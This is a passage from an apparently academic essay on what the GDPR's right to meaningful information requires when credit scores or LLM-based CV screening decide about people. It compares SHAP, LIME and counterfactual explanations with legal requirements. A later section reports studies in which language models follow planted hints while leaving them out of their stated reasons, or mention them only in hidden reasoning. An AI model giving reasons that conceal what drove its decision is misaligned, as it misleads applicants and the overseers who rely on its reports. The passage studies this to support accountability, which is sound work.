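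In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues tested a weaker condition. They call an explanation informative if the recipient can learn something from it about how the model treats other people that she could not infer from her own result. SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which can apply any number of yes-or-no tests to a person's data, even when the explanations of many people are collected. They are informative for trees of limited depth if the recipient knows the limit.

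The test is strict because it counts only what the recipient can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues accept that attributions are useful hints for developers looking for faults. Real scoring models are also finite. But their result implies a duty that no court has yet considered, to tell the applicant how simple the model is, because she can't draw any conclusion from her shares without knowing this.

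### Can the person use it to contest the decision?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows an earlier article by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale in arguing that even an accurate attribution is not meaningful if the person affected can't use it to contest the decision.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined what an applicant can prove with such an explanation. In one of their examples, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That seems absurd, so she might take it as proof that the lender got her case wrong. They show that even if a larger loan should not have helped, she has proved only that the model is inaccurate for somebody similar to her. Almost every model makes some errors, and its decision about her may still be right.

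Their theorems cover LIME, counterfactual explanations and a method that states rules sufficient for a result, but not SHAP. In a footnote they consider one variant of Shapley values and judge it weaker still, because it relies on the model's results for people quite unlike the applicant. They recommend three other kinds of evidence:

- wrong data about the applicant, with a chance to run the model on the corrected data
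- facts that the model never considered and that would change the outcome
- the results of other models that the firm could equally well have chosen

As an example of the last item, if a lender trains 100 equally good models and 40 of them would accept the applicant, a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her, provided her data are correct. She could argue that the refusal was close to a coin toss.

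Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR already gives people a right to all this evidence. They are clearly right about the applicant's own data, and the Court of Justice has allowed information about the effect of changed data as one form of explanation. But the Court requires an account of the procedure that the firm "actually applied", and the firm did not apply the other 99 models.

Their standard is also higher than the Court's, which requires an explanation to enable someone to contest a decision, not to prove that the decision is wrong. If the default in the invented case is a mistake, attribution is useful to the applicant because the default has the largest share, and without it she would score 0.4.

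Now suppose the two card applications are the mistake. Correcting them would raise her score to 0.2, and the lender would have to accept her. But their share is −0.70 and she was 0.8 short, so she would probably conclude that correcting them would not be enough. The letter would be accurate, but because of it she would probably drop a case that she would have won.

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared what several areas of European law require of explanations with what the available methods offered. It found that the methods fell short, especially in showing that an explanation was correct and how certain it was.

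### When the model only adds

Attribution works best on additive scorecards, the points-based models that lenders have used for decades and that SCHUFA has chosen for its new score. Günther and colleagues note that for these models SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, minus that contribution's average over the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also exempt linear models from their result.

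Even then, the applicant learns from the share only what her own value is worth. A scorecard might give four years of history 0.8 fewer points than 12 years and give five years any number of points. For this reason, Günther and colleagues found SHAP uninformative even for additive models if their parts can be arbitrarily complicated. A published table of points shows what the other values are worth.

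The firm can also fix one baseline in advance, use it for everybody and state it in the letter. The average of applicants who only just passed is a sensible choice. Suppose that average is 0.5 defaults, 1.4 card applications and three years of history, which gives a score of exactly 0. The refused applicant's shares are then −0.60, −0.30 and +0.10, and they add up to −0.80, the whole distance between her and acceptance. She learns more about the refusal from this than from a comparison with the average customer, who passed by a wide margin. Adjusting the comparison group to each applicant is risky, because doing so changed the main reason in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

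Disclosing the baseline can let an applicant work out the firm's weights. Suppose she has one default, the letter gives a baseline of 0.5 for the comparison group, and her share is −0.60. Dividing −0.60 by the difference of 0.5 gives −1.2, the weight in the formula. The Wiesbaden court let SCHUFA keep its exact coefficients and the make-up of its comparison groups secret, and a baseline drawn from one of those groups would presumably be secret as well. A firm could protect its weights by rounding the shares heavily or giving only their order, but the applicant could then no longer add them up to check her score.

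## Can counterfactual explanations supply it?

An applicant who reads that her card applications lowered her score by 0.70 will want to know whether she would have got the loan without them. A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a few months before the GDPR began to apply. In their example, a bank tells a customer that it refused him a loan because he earned £30,000 a year and that £45,000 would have been enough.

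Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued earlier that year that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt now proposed that firms give people counterfactuals anyway, for every automated decision, favourable or not, even where a person had taken part in it. The counterfactuals were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

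### Searching for the nearest successful applicant

The software leaves the model as it is and looks for an invented person who resembles the applicant as closely as possible but gets the desired result. In symbols, it looks for the data x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the applicant's data, f the model, y′ the result she wants and d the distance between her and the invented person, x′. The first term grows as the model's result for x′ gets further from y′, and the second grows as x′ moves away from her. λ sets the weight of the first term. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ and repeats until the result is close enough to the target.

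The answer depends heavily on how the firm measures distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a customer's value for feature k and the median value. Five more years of credit history then add little to the distance if customers' histories differ by decades. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result fits in a sentence.

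They compared distance measures on data about law students. A small neural network with 941 weights predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and they searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they added up squared differences, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the weighted distance, the changes were to the exam score and, for the two Black students, also to race. One of them would have needed to be white and to score 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

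### Four true answers to one refusal

The invented lender from the last section uses the formula f = 1.0 − 1.2D − 0.5K + 0.1H and refuses anyone who scores below 0. The applicant has one default (D), two card applications in the last year (K) and four years of credit history (H), so she scores −0.8. The lender could truthfully tell her that any of the changes below would have reversed the refusal.

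To find the nearest one, it must decide how far apart a default and no default are. The weighted distance can't settle this because its formula would divide by the median deviation, which is zero. The lender's customers average 0.2 defaults, so at least four in five have none. Suppose the lender instead counts one card application, or six years of history, as one step. The last two columns give the distance if a default also counts as one step, and if it counts as two because defaults are rarer.

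| What would have been different | New score | Distance, default = 1 step | Distance, default = 2 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No default | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| No card applications | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Twelve years of history | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| One card application and seven years of history | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

One card application fewer would not have been enough, because it would have left her at −0.3.

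If the lender uses the first distance, it tells her about the default, and she may check whether the debt is hers. If it uses the second, it tells her about the twelve years, and she concludes that she has to wait eight years. The statement about card applications would lead her to stop applying for cards. All three statements are true, and the lender decides which one she receives.

Each statement is also exact, because the lender ran its real model on the changed data, whereas LIME relies on an approximation of the model. If both card applications are a mistake, a letter saying that the lender would have accepted her without them gives her a reason to contest the refusal, which SHAP's share of −0.70 did not.

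### Do counterfactuals describe the logic?

Counterfactuals easily meet the Court of Justice's requirements on form. A sentence about card applications is short and contains no formula (requirements 4 and 5), and a firm can produce a counterfactual for a model of any complexity (requirement 6).

Counterfactuals do less well on content. The explanation must cover both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's case (requirement 3), and a counterfactual covers only the result. It also names only the data it changes, which is too little for requirement 2. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part in the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union goes slightly further in its press release than in the judgment, saying that the person must be able to understand how the controller used her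 data as well as which data it used.

Requirement 1, an account of the procedure actually applied, is again the hardest to meet. Unlike the first invented lender, the second subtracts an additional 0.6 from anyone who has both a default and at least two recent card applications, which gives the applicant a score of −1.4. Without the default she would score 0.4 at either lender, and without the card applications 0.2. Both lenders could therefore send her the same two sentences, although only the second has the extra rule.

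Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell presented it as an advantage that counterfactuals "do not attempt to convey the logic involved", because the inner workings of a large model may be impossible to convey to a lay person. Later in the article, though, they call counterfactuals a minimal way of informing people about that logic. They were judging counterfactuals against the GDPR, which they read as requiring only a general overview of the system. The Court has since required more, so a counterfactual alone no longer exceeds what the law demands.

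A counterfactual would have helped CK notice that Dun & Bradstreet had apparently used a different score from the one it showed her. The score she saw was already good, so no change in her data could have turned it into an acceptance. To give her a counterfactual, the company would have had to start from the score that counted against her. But she would still not have learned how the company arrived at that score, which requirement 7 demands.

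### Who chooses the answer?

Different software produces different explanations even when the firm has no wish to mislead. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms give for a single case and finds that they vary widely. This does little harm if the firm and the applicant want the same thing, but if they are opponents, the firm can pick the explanation that is hardest to dispute. The hypothetical lender would benefit from citing credit history, where the applicant is unlikely to find a mistake.

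Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this problem "explanation hacking" and want firms to give the explanation that best shows why they made the decision. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough for someone who wants to contest the decision. An applicant's race may be a minor factor, but he has grounds for a complaint if the firm would have accepted him had he been white and everything else unchanged.

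They also point out that contesting a decision and doing better next time call for different counterfactuals. People who want to reapply need to know what they can change, while people who want to complain need to know what the firm should not have used or has recorded wrongly. Much of the technical work is about the next application, and a common refinement makes the software skip features that people cannot change. That filter would remove the default from the invented applicant's list, because nobody can undo a past default. If the debt is not hers, she would lose the information she needs most for her complaint.

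Checking for discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A model might refuse a Black woman and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Checking every combination of changes takes three counterfactuals for two suspect features and 31 for five. Even these checks miss racial discrimination if the model has no column for race but uses postcodes that stand in for it.

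The usual remedy is to give people several varied counterfactuals. Starting the search from different random points often produces different ones. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reviews work on such sets. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, see the benefit in letting applicants choose among the options using knowledge of their own lives that the firm lacks. They also discuss tools that let people try out changes themselves, but expect firms to resist these tools for fear of losing trade secrets or letting applicants game the model.

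The fear about secrets has some basis. If the applicant learns that twelve years of history would have been just enough, and that one card application and seven years would have been too, she can work out that the lender treats one application like five years of history. The Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe wants SCHUFA to explain how it weighs its ratings against each other, and these two statements do that for two features. If the formula only adds, a few well-chosen counterfactuals therefore reveal part of the procedure and part of what the lender wanted to keep secret.

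The wording of paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could help here. The Court of Justice wrote of a variation in "the personal data taken into account", and a national court could read this as covering all the data the firm used. The lender would then owe the applicant one statement for each feature:

- With no default, it would have accepted her.
- With no card applications, it would have accepted her, but one fewer would not have been enough.
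- With twelve years of credit history, it would have accepted her.

This lists all the data used, and the lender can no longer leave out the inconvenient statement. An agency with 250 criteria would have to group them, and for many groups it could say only that no change within the group would have altered the result. The applicant would still not learn about a rule like the extra deduction.

### Does the advice still hold next year?

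Suppose the applicant makes no card applications for a year and then tries again. She now has five years of history, and the old formula would give her 0.3. But the lender has refitted its model to worse repayment figures, and the constant has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6. She scores −0.1, and the lender refuses her again.

This can happen even if the economy has not changed, because a firm could usually have trained several models that fit its data about equally well. *ElliCE* (2026) explains that advice valid for one of these models can fail under another, and proposes a search for counterfactuals that hold across a whole set of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys similar work, including methods that allow for new data and for people who follow the advice only approximately.

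It is hard to tell how well these methods work. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested them on four datasets, with five neural networks for each and eight kinds of change to the model. The published robustness scores were not comparable. Guarantees against small changes in a model's weights gave little indication of whether the advice would survive retraining. A high score can also mislead if a method finds answers for only a few people, or if its advice requires much larger changes.

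The law gives firms less reason to want robust counterfactuals than the research might suggest. Paragraph 62 is about what "would have led" to a different result in the decision already taken. A cautious lender might tell the applicant that no card applications and eight years of history would have been enough. That is true, as those changes give a score of 0.6, but she wouldn't learn that she needed only the first. If both card applications turn out to be mistakes, she may again drop a case she would have won. A firm that wants to give advice for the future should therefore give it separately and say that its model may change.

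### Advice that nobody can follow

Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she were three years younger. Software can avoid this by leaving age unchanged, at least when the purpose is advice. Other bad advice is less obvious. In the invented case, the statement about one card application and seven years of history suggests waiting three years. But the model counts only applications from the last year, so the applicant would already score 0.3 after one year without any. The search missed this because it treats the features as independent.

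Huang and Grote report that Karimi and colleagues proposed in 2021 to look for the smallest action that would lead to acceptance, using a model of how one feature affects another. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had deliberately left causes out, because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay person. They also thought that someone looking for mistakes in her data doesn't need a causal model, since it is reasonable to treat such mistakes as independent of each other. For example, if a clerk records a card application that never happened, the length of her credit history doesn't change.

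Both views can be right, because causal constraints improve advice about the next application, while a plain recalculation is more useful to someone contesting the decision on the last one.

Even possible changes differ in how much effort they take. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 online workers which counterfactuals they preferred. The workers chose the nearest one, by the usual measure, in only 63.81% of cases. A model of how people judge and choose between counterfactuals predicted their choices with 84.37% accuracy. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model being explained so that its counterfactuals are plausible and people can act on them.

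### What people learn from them

The Court of Justice wants people to understand the reasons for a decision well enough to contest it, so it matters how people use counterfactual explanations. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports that a review of 117 papers on these explanations found that only 21% included any test with users.

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 127 people and an invented app that estimated whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five facts, such as weight and the number of drinks. In the first 40 cases, participants guessed the app's result and then saw the right answer. One group also got a counterfactual ("If John had drunk 3 units instead of 4"), another got a causal explanation ("because he drank 4 units"), and a third got no explanation. Then they judged 40 new cases without help.

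Over both rounds, the counterfactual group guessed 63.6% of the verdicts correctly, the group given causes 61.4% and the group without explanations 59.0%. Giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%. The counterfactual group did reliably better than the group without explanations, but only by about two cases in 40. It did not do reliably better than the group given causes, although it was clearly more satisfied with its explanations and trusted the app more. People also learned more easily from facts with two values, such as a full or empty stomach, than from quantities such as weight, and credit models rely heavily on quantities.

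*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared counterfactuals with SHAP. Its 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model that used ten features. Each received no explanation, SHAP values, an ordinary counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature instead of a single value. In the first 20 cases, where participants saw the model's prediction, only the interval group estimated the true price reliably better than the group without explanations.

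Röber and colleagues describe this as clear evidence that intervals are superior. But they found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, so the ordinary counterfactuals and SHAP may not be much worse. The next task, predicting the model's output, is closer to what the Court requires. After the first 20 cases and feedback on each new one, no group predicted it reliably better than the people who received no explanation.

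These two experiments are evidence against both methods. Someone who cannot predict a model's decisions after seeing dozens of explained cases has not learned much about the procedure it applies, and a refused applicant usually sees only her own case.

Spotting wrong decisions is a different skill. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications after eight practice cases. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with one of four kinds of explanation. In the planned comparison, neither feature-based explanations nor counterfactuals improved accuracy enough to pass the study's statistical threshold.

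Counterfactuals did better in a further analysis that separated the AI's right and wrong recommendations. They increased people's reliance on the AI more when it was right, and increased accuracy more when it was wrong, though the second result was less certain. This suggests that counterfactuals helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but participants found them harder to understand than feature-based explanations.

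Together with the driving experiment, this means that ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. People who liked their counterfactuals became only slightly better at predicting drivers' verdicts, while participants in the loan study seem to have benefited from explanations they found difficult. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated insulin app, in which people who received explanations tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong. A firm that tests its letters by asking customers whether they are satisfied would miss these effects, and a judge who asks only whether a letter is easy to read could miss them too.

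More trust isn't a benefit in this setting either, because an applicant who trusts the lender more is less likely to look for its mistakes. In Röber and colleagues' last task, the interval group left the estimate to the AI more often than the group without explanations, at least when it could see all the facts about a house. The study did not vary how good the AI was, so it cannot show whether that trust was justified.

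None of these three experiments put participants in the position of a refused applicant deciding whether to complain. The nearest evidence comes from another study that Warren and colleagues review, in which counterfactual explanations helped people notice unfair treatment in individual cases. A better test for the legal question would give people a refusal based on a false record and count how many find the error and contest it.

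### Help with asking the right question

Such a test might well show that people need help. Huang and Grote describe Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skilled service jobs after doing badly on personality tests. His complaint depends on the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he must also show that his illness affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. He would not think to ask about the test unless he suspected it.

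For this reason, they would back up their what-if questions with a case worker who knows the law, the field and the model and can suggest what to ask. They admit this costs money.

In the invented case, a case worker would start by having the applicant go through her file. If she did not recognise the card applications, she would first ask what the score would be without them. The answer, 0.2, would be enough for her to demand that the lender look at her case again. The GDPR gives her a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", but the person who intervenes works for the firm whose decision she is contesting. Article 22 does not give her a case worker of her own, so she would have to find one at a consumer organisation or pay a lawyer.

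## What changes when a large language model makes the decision?

The lender's model has an input for card applications, so a case worker can ask what an applicant's score would be with two fewer applications. A CV is free text and isn't divided into such inputs. Employers can now give the whole text to a large language model, a neural network with billions of parameters, trained to predict text, and ask it whether to invite the applicant to an interview.

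### How a language model judges a CV

The employer or its software supplier writes a prompt that sets out the job's requirements, the screening rules and the form of the answer. The software adds the CV, and the model generates its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, often partly at random. This process produces both the score and the written reasons. A bank could process a loan file the same way, with payslips and a letter about an old debt in place of the CV.

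*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six forms of judgment: a yes or no, a grade, a numerical score, an assessment of each qualification, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of several. It tested four models on 210 specially written CVs for 14 jobs. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. When a model had to choose between two CVs, their order in the prompt significantly affected its choice, so an applicant could lose because of where the software had placed her CV.

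The evidence that firms use large language models is clearest for hiring. Talenteria, which sells recruitment software, told the campaign group Privacy International that it scores candidates with OpenAI's GPT-5 models (Talenteria, 2026). *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats an estimate that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI to filter or rank applicants, but that figure is not limited to language models. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found employers scoring and ranking CVs automatically (ICO, *Key findings*). Many did not think they were making automated decisions, so they gave applicants no meaningful information about the logic behind them.

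In public benefits, fixed rules may make the decision while a language model only writes the letter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes this arrangement as increasingly common.

The judgments on credit scores and on Uber's and Ola's drivers concerned statistical models and fixed rules. Regulators have begun to look at CV tools. In September 2026 Spain's data protection authority warned a company that planned to score CVs with AI (AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026)). The warning is not a ruling, as the company had not yet switched the tool on, and the notice mentions only artificial intelligence, so the tool may not be a language model. The company had said that a person would take the final decision. The authority replied that this person must be able to assess the score critically, and that whether Article 22 applies depends on how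 the tool really works (El Derecho's *La AEPD recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en análisis de CV* (2026)). The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027 (Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*).

### A procedure that does not hold still

SCHUFA could have listed its 250 criteria. An employer that uses a language model can list what it put into the prompt, but anything in the CV might affect the decision, including the applicant's writing style. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes a test of Talenteria and a second platform, Manatal, in early 2026. Both gave higher scores to CVs written by ChatGPT than to CVs written by people, although one of the ChatGPT versions had a placeholder instead of a degree. Talenteria replied that a CV that follows the job description's wording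 may seem a better match because it contains more of the same terms.

The same file can also get different results. Privacy International sent one CV to ten identical advertisements for a legal officer, and Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. In a later round with a cut-off of 6, two of the identical applicants scored below it and the others passed. Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that anyone with the full model and the applicant's data can work out her result, but here that person could work out only how likely each result was.

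A firm can remove this randomness by having the software always pick the most probable continuation. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran freely available models this way, and all 1,264 repeated questions got the same answer as before. Firms that rent a model may not have this option, since Arunkumar V could not control the setting in the leading commercial models. A fixed answer also does not make the decision less arbitrary. If a model puts the probability of "reject" at 55% and of "invite" at 45%, the software will reject the applicant every time, and she will not learn that the decision was close.

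The prompt and the supplier's updates change the procedure too. Talenteria used to score candidates on broad criteria such as skills and education, and now takes more specific ones from the job description. It releases a new version about once a month, and some customers can choose the model. Two employers using the same product may therefore apply different procedures. An applicant who asks in July about a rejection in February may be asking about a procedure that is no longer in use.

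A large language model makes it easier for a lay person to read the principles the employer wanted applied, because the prompt is written in ordinary language. But the prompt doesn't show whether or how the model applied them. The employer usually cannot find that out by inspecting the model, because the employer buys from a recruitment platform, which rents the model from a company such as OpenAI.

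### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Talenteria gave one applicant 7 out of 10 and told the recruiter that the applicant had less than three years of relevant experience, "below the 7-year threshold for a higher score". A sentence like this looks like the explanation that the Court of Justice requires, because it is short, concerns her case and gives her something she can answer. But the platforms' summaries varied between identical candidates, and neither platform explained how it got from the CV to the score.

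*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's stated reasons can be unfaithful. Reasons are incomplete if they omit a factor that influenced the decision, and unsound if they include one that did not. In the paper's example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and favors the woman by 74% to 26%. If her sex or age affected the result and the model wrote only about her problem-solving skills, its reasons would be incomplete.

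Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. In one version, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often follow such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found the same in reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises both studies.

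Newer studies distinguish a model's train of thought, which users often don't see, from the answer they receive. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 freely available reasoning models. The model mentioned the hint only in its train of thought in 55.4% of cases and nowhere in 11.8%. In the remaining cases, about a third, the answer itself mentioned it. One model in *Lie to Me* (2026) mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its trains of thought but in none of its answers.

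In recruitment, the hint might be a note in the file that the manager already has someone in mind. The reasons given to a rejected applicant would probably be based on the model's answer and omit the note. The model's train of thought is better evidence than its answer, so an employer that can see it should keep it.

These percentages are rough. *Lie to Me* rated the same models as faithful in 69.7% or 82.6% of cases, depending on which software judged the texts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, but an applicant has a right to know which of her data the employer used even if leaving it out counts as faithful. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites earlier work that found unfaithful reasoning without any hint, for instance when a model answered yes to both "Is X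 greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

#### Do the reasons help anyone predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked them to answer a yes-or-no question about each person, with reasons, such as whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Other models then tried to predict each model's answer for a similar person who differed in one or two facts, once with the reasons and once without.

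The result is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons deliver:

gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are 70% correct without the reasons and 77% correct with them, the gain is 0.07 / 0.30, or 23%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own reasons also helped more than reasons written by a different model, even a stronger one, that had reached the same judgment. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own judgment contains information that another model's explanation lacks.

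But in 5% to 15% of cases, the reasons led every predictor to the wrong answer. The figure was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that one should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

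Language models made the predictions in this study. In Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment, explanations did not help people predict what a model would do, so a rejected applicant who receives a single letter might learn less than these figures suggest.

Applicants are often told that something is missing, and Rastogi tested reasons of this kind from language models. The models read a short profile of each option and answered quiz questions, such as which of several films had the director who died last. They then had to name an option they had ruled out and say what its profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact and asked the question again, and for comparison also asked it with an irrelevant sentence added instead. When three small models chose among four options, cases in which only the missing fact changed the choice outnumbered cases in which only the irrelevant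 sentence did by 3.57 to 1. Three other models showed no reliable effect, and neither did the first three with six options. When a model named a specific fact as missing, the profile already contained that fact about 32% of the time.

That last finding is useful to applicants. An applicant who is told in her rejection that she has no driving licence can check her CV. If the licence is listed there, she has good grounds to contest the decision, whether or not the supposed lack of a licence caused the rejection.

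#### What follows for "actually applied"

Under requirement 1, the difficulty is that the procedure produces the model's reasons along with the score, and those reasons may or may not describe the procedure. An employer that copies them into a letter without checking them risks repeating the problem in CK.

Article 15(1)(h) applies because no person made the decision, and the Court of Justice tied the explanation to how the controller used the data. Both points weigh against an employer's objection that human recruiters also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions, although Górski's comparison with judges, who publish reasons but not their thought processes, supports it. The employer can include the model's reasons in the letter once it has tested them. Under the criterion in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the explanation should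 mention an added fact if, and only if, adding it changed the decision.

Employers can also build the reasons into the procedure by having the model answer only narrow questions, such as how many years of bookkeeping the CV shows, and using a fixed rule to turn the answers into points. The applicant can check each answer against her CV and add up the points herself, much as she could with SCHUFA's new score. The only step that remains opaque is how the model gets its answers from the text.

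Such a rule does not help if a language model explains it badly. Arunkumar V had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US public housing. One family had too much money and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The model mentioned only the money, so a family that acted on the letter would have been refused again. When several rules applied, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full still did not show the person how to get a different result. Asking for every rule helped all the models that had room to improve. Because the rules are known, the agency can also check the letter automatically before sending it.

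### Which passages counted?

Attribution also works on text. The software divides the CV into sentences, removes some at random, and measures how probable the model's original answer still is. After many removals, it fits a linear formula with one weight per sentence, much as LIME does with features. *ContextCite* (2024) is the best-known method of this kind. The employer can treat the sentences of its own prompt the same way to find out which instructions mattered. The employer should measure the probability of "reject" rather than of the whole answer, because otherwise the weights will partly reflect the wording of the reasons.

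The simplest test reruns the model with one sentence removed at a time. For a CV of 30 sentences this takes 31 runs, including one with the full text. Testing every pair as well takes another 435, and every combination would take about a billion. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) looks for ways to estimate the effect of every single-sentence removal with fewer runs. Other methods save runs by using the model's internal signals, such as its attention, the weights it places on earlier parts of the text (*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025)). An employer that rents the model usually cannot see these signals. If it cannot see the probabilities of the model's answers either, it has to run each version of the CV many times and count the answers. At 50 runs each, the 31 versions need 1,550 runs.

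Researchers test such a method by removing random sets of sentences, adding up their weights to predict the effect of each removal, and comparing the order of the predicted and measured effects. A perfect match scores 1. This is a fair test, but a method that scores well can still give wrong advice.

Suppose an applicant's CV mentions her accounting certificate in two places, and the model invites her with a probability of 80% if either mention is there and 20% if neither is. Removing one sentence at a time doesn't change the probability, so a method that does this gives both mentions a weight of zero, although the certificate got her the invitation. A linear formula fitted to all four combinations of the mentions being present or absent gives each a weight of 30 percentage points. It predicts that removing one mention would lower her probability by 30 points, but the probability would stay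 at 80%. Its predictions still score 0.82 on the test, because they put the combinations in nearly the right order.

An employer explaining a decision should therefore group CV sentences that state the same fact, as a lender should group columns that describe the same default. Even then, attribution can only test the effect of removing text that is in the CV, so it cannot show that an applicant failed because her CV did not mention a licence.

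### Changing one fact and running the file again

An employer can also test the model without examining its internals, by changing one fact in a CV and running each version many times. For example, if a hypothetical applicant for an office job has a two-year career break, the employer could run the CV with and without the break 100 times each, using the same prompt and model.

| Version of the CV | Rejections in 100 runs |
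| --- | --- |
| As she sent it | 70 |
| Without the career break | 40 |
| With a different first name | 71 |
| Same facts, reworded by an AI model | 52 |

With 100 runs of each version, chance can easily move the difference between two versions by up to 13 points. The break therefore matters, and the wording very probably does. The result for the name can't rule out an effect of 10 points. To narrow the margin to 3 points, the employer would need about 1,800 runs of each version. A better way to look for discrimination is to change the names on many applicants' CVs, as Roy and colleagues did. They found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or caste in the four models they tested.

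A fair comparison of scores before and after a change requires repeated runs. When Privacy International added a language requirement to a job on Manatal, a candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. But identical submissions of another CV had scored 55% and 78% on the same platform, so one rerun cannot show whether the requirement caused the rise.

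The employer could now tell the applicant that its system rejects her CV in about 7 runs out of 10, that it would do so in 4 without the career break, and that the wording of the CV also affected the result. Like other counterfactuals, this explanation meets requirements 4 to 6 and the half of requirement 3 that concerns the result in her own case.

It also raises a question that paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not address. The Court of Justice wrote of changes that "would have led" to a different result, but without the break she would probably, not certainly, have been invited. A national court would have to decide whether a change in the odds is enough. The first row could help the applicant more, because in 30 runs out of 100 the employer would have invited her on the CV she sent. Freiesleben and colleagues wanted applicants to see the results of alternative models, whereas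 these conflicting results come from the procedure that the employer applied.

Requirement 2 needs more. The employer can list all the text it gave the model, but reruns show the effects only of the parts that somebody thought to change. An employer that varied only qualifications and names would not discover that the wording mattered. It could let the applicant choose some of the changes, as Huang and Grote propose. It could also ask the model which edit would reverse its decision, and then run that edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming edits that work. Prompts that steered the models towards human-like reasons produced edits that looked more convincing but worked less often.

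The reruns meet requirement 1 only in part. They show how the procedure responds to her data, but the employer must add the principles it set in the prompt, the cut-off, and the fact that chance plays a role. For requirement 7, the employer needs the score it used at the time, because a rerun may produce a different one.

All of this has to be done with the same model version and prompt that were used to judge her. The employer can store the prompt, but the supplier decides how long the old model stays available. An employer that depends on a supplier would do well to run the variations when it rejects someone, without waiting for a request.

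## What can mechanistic interpretability add?

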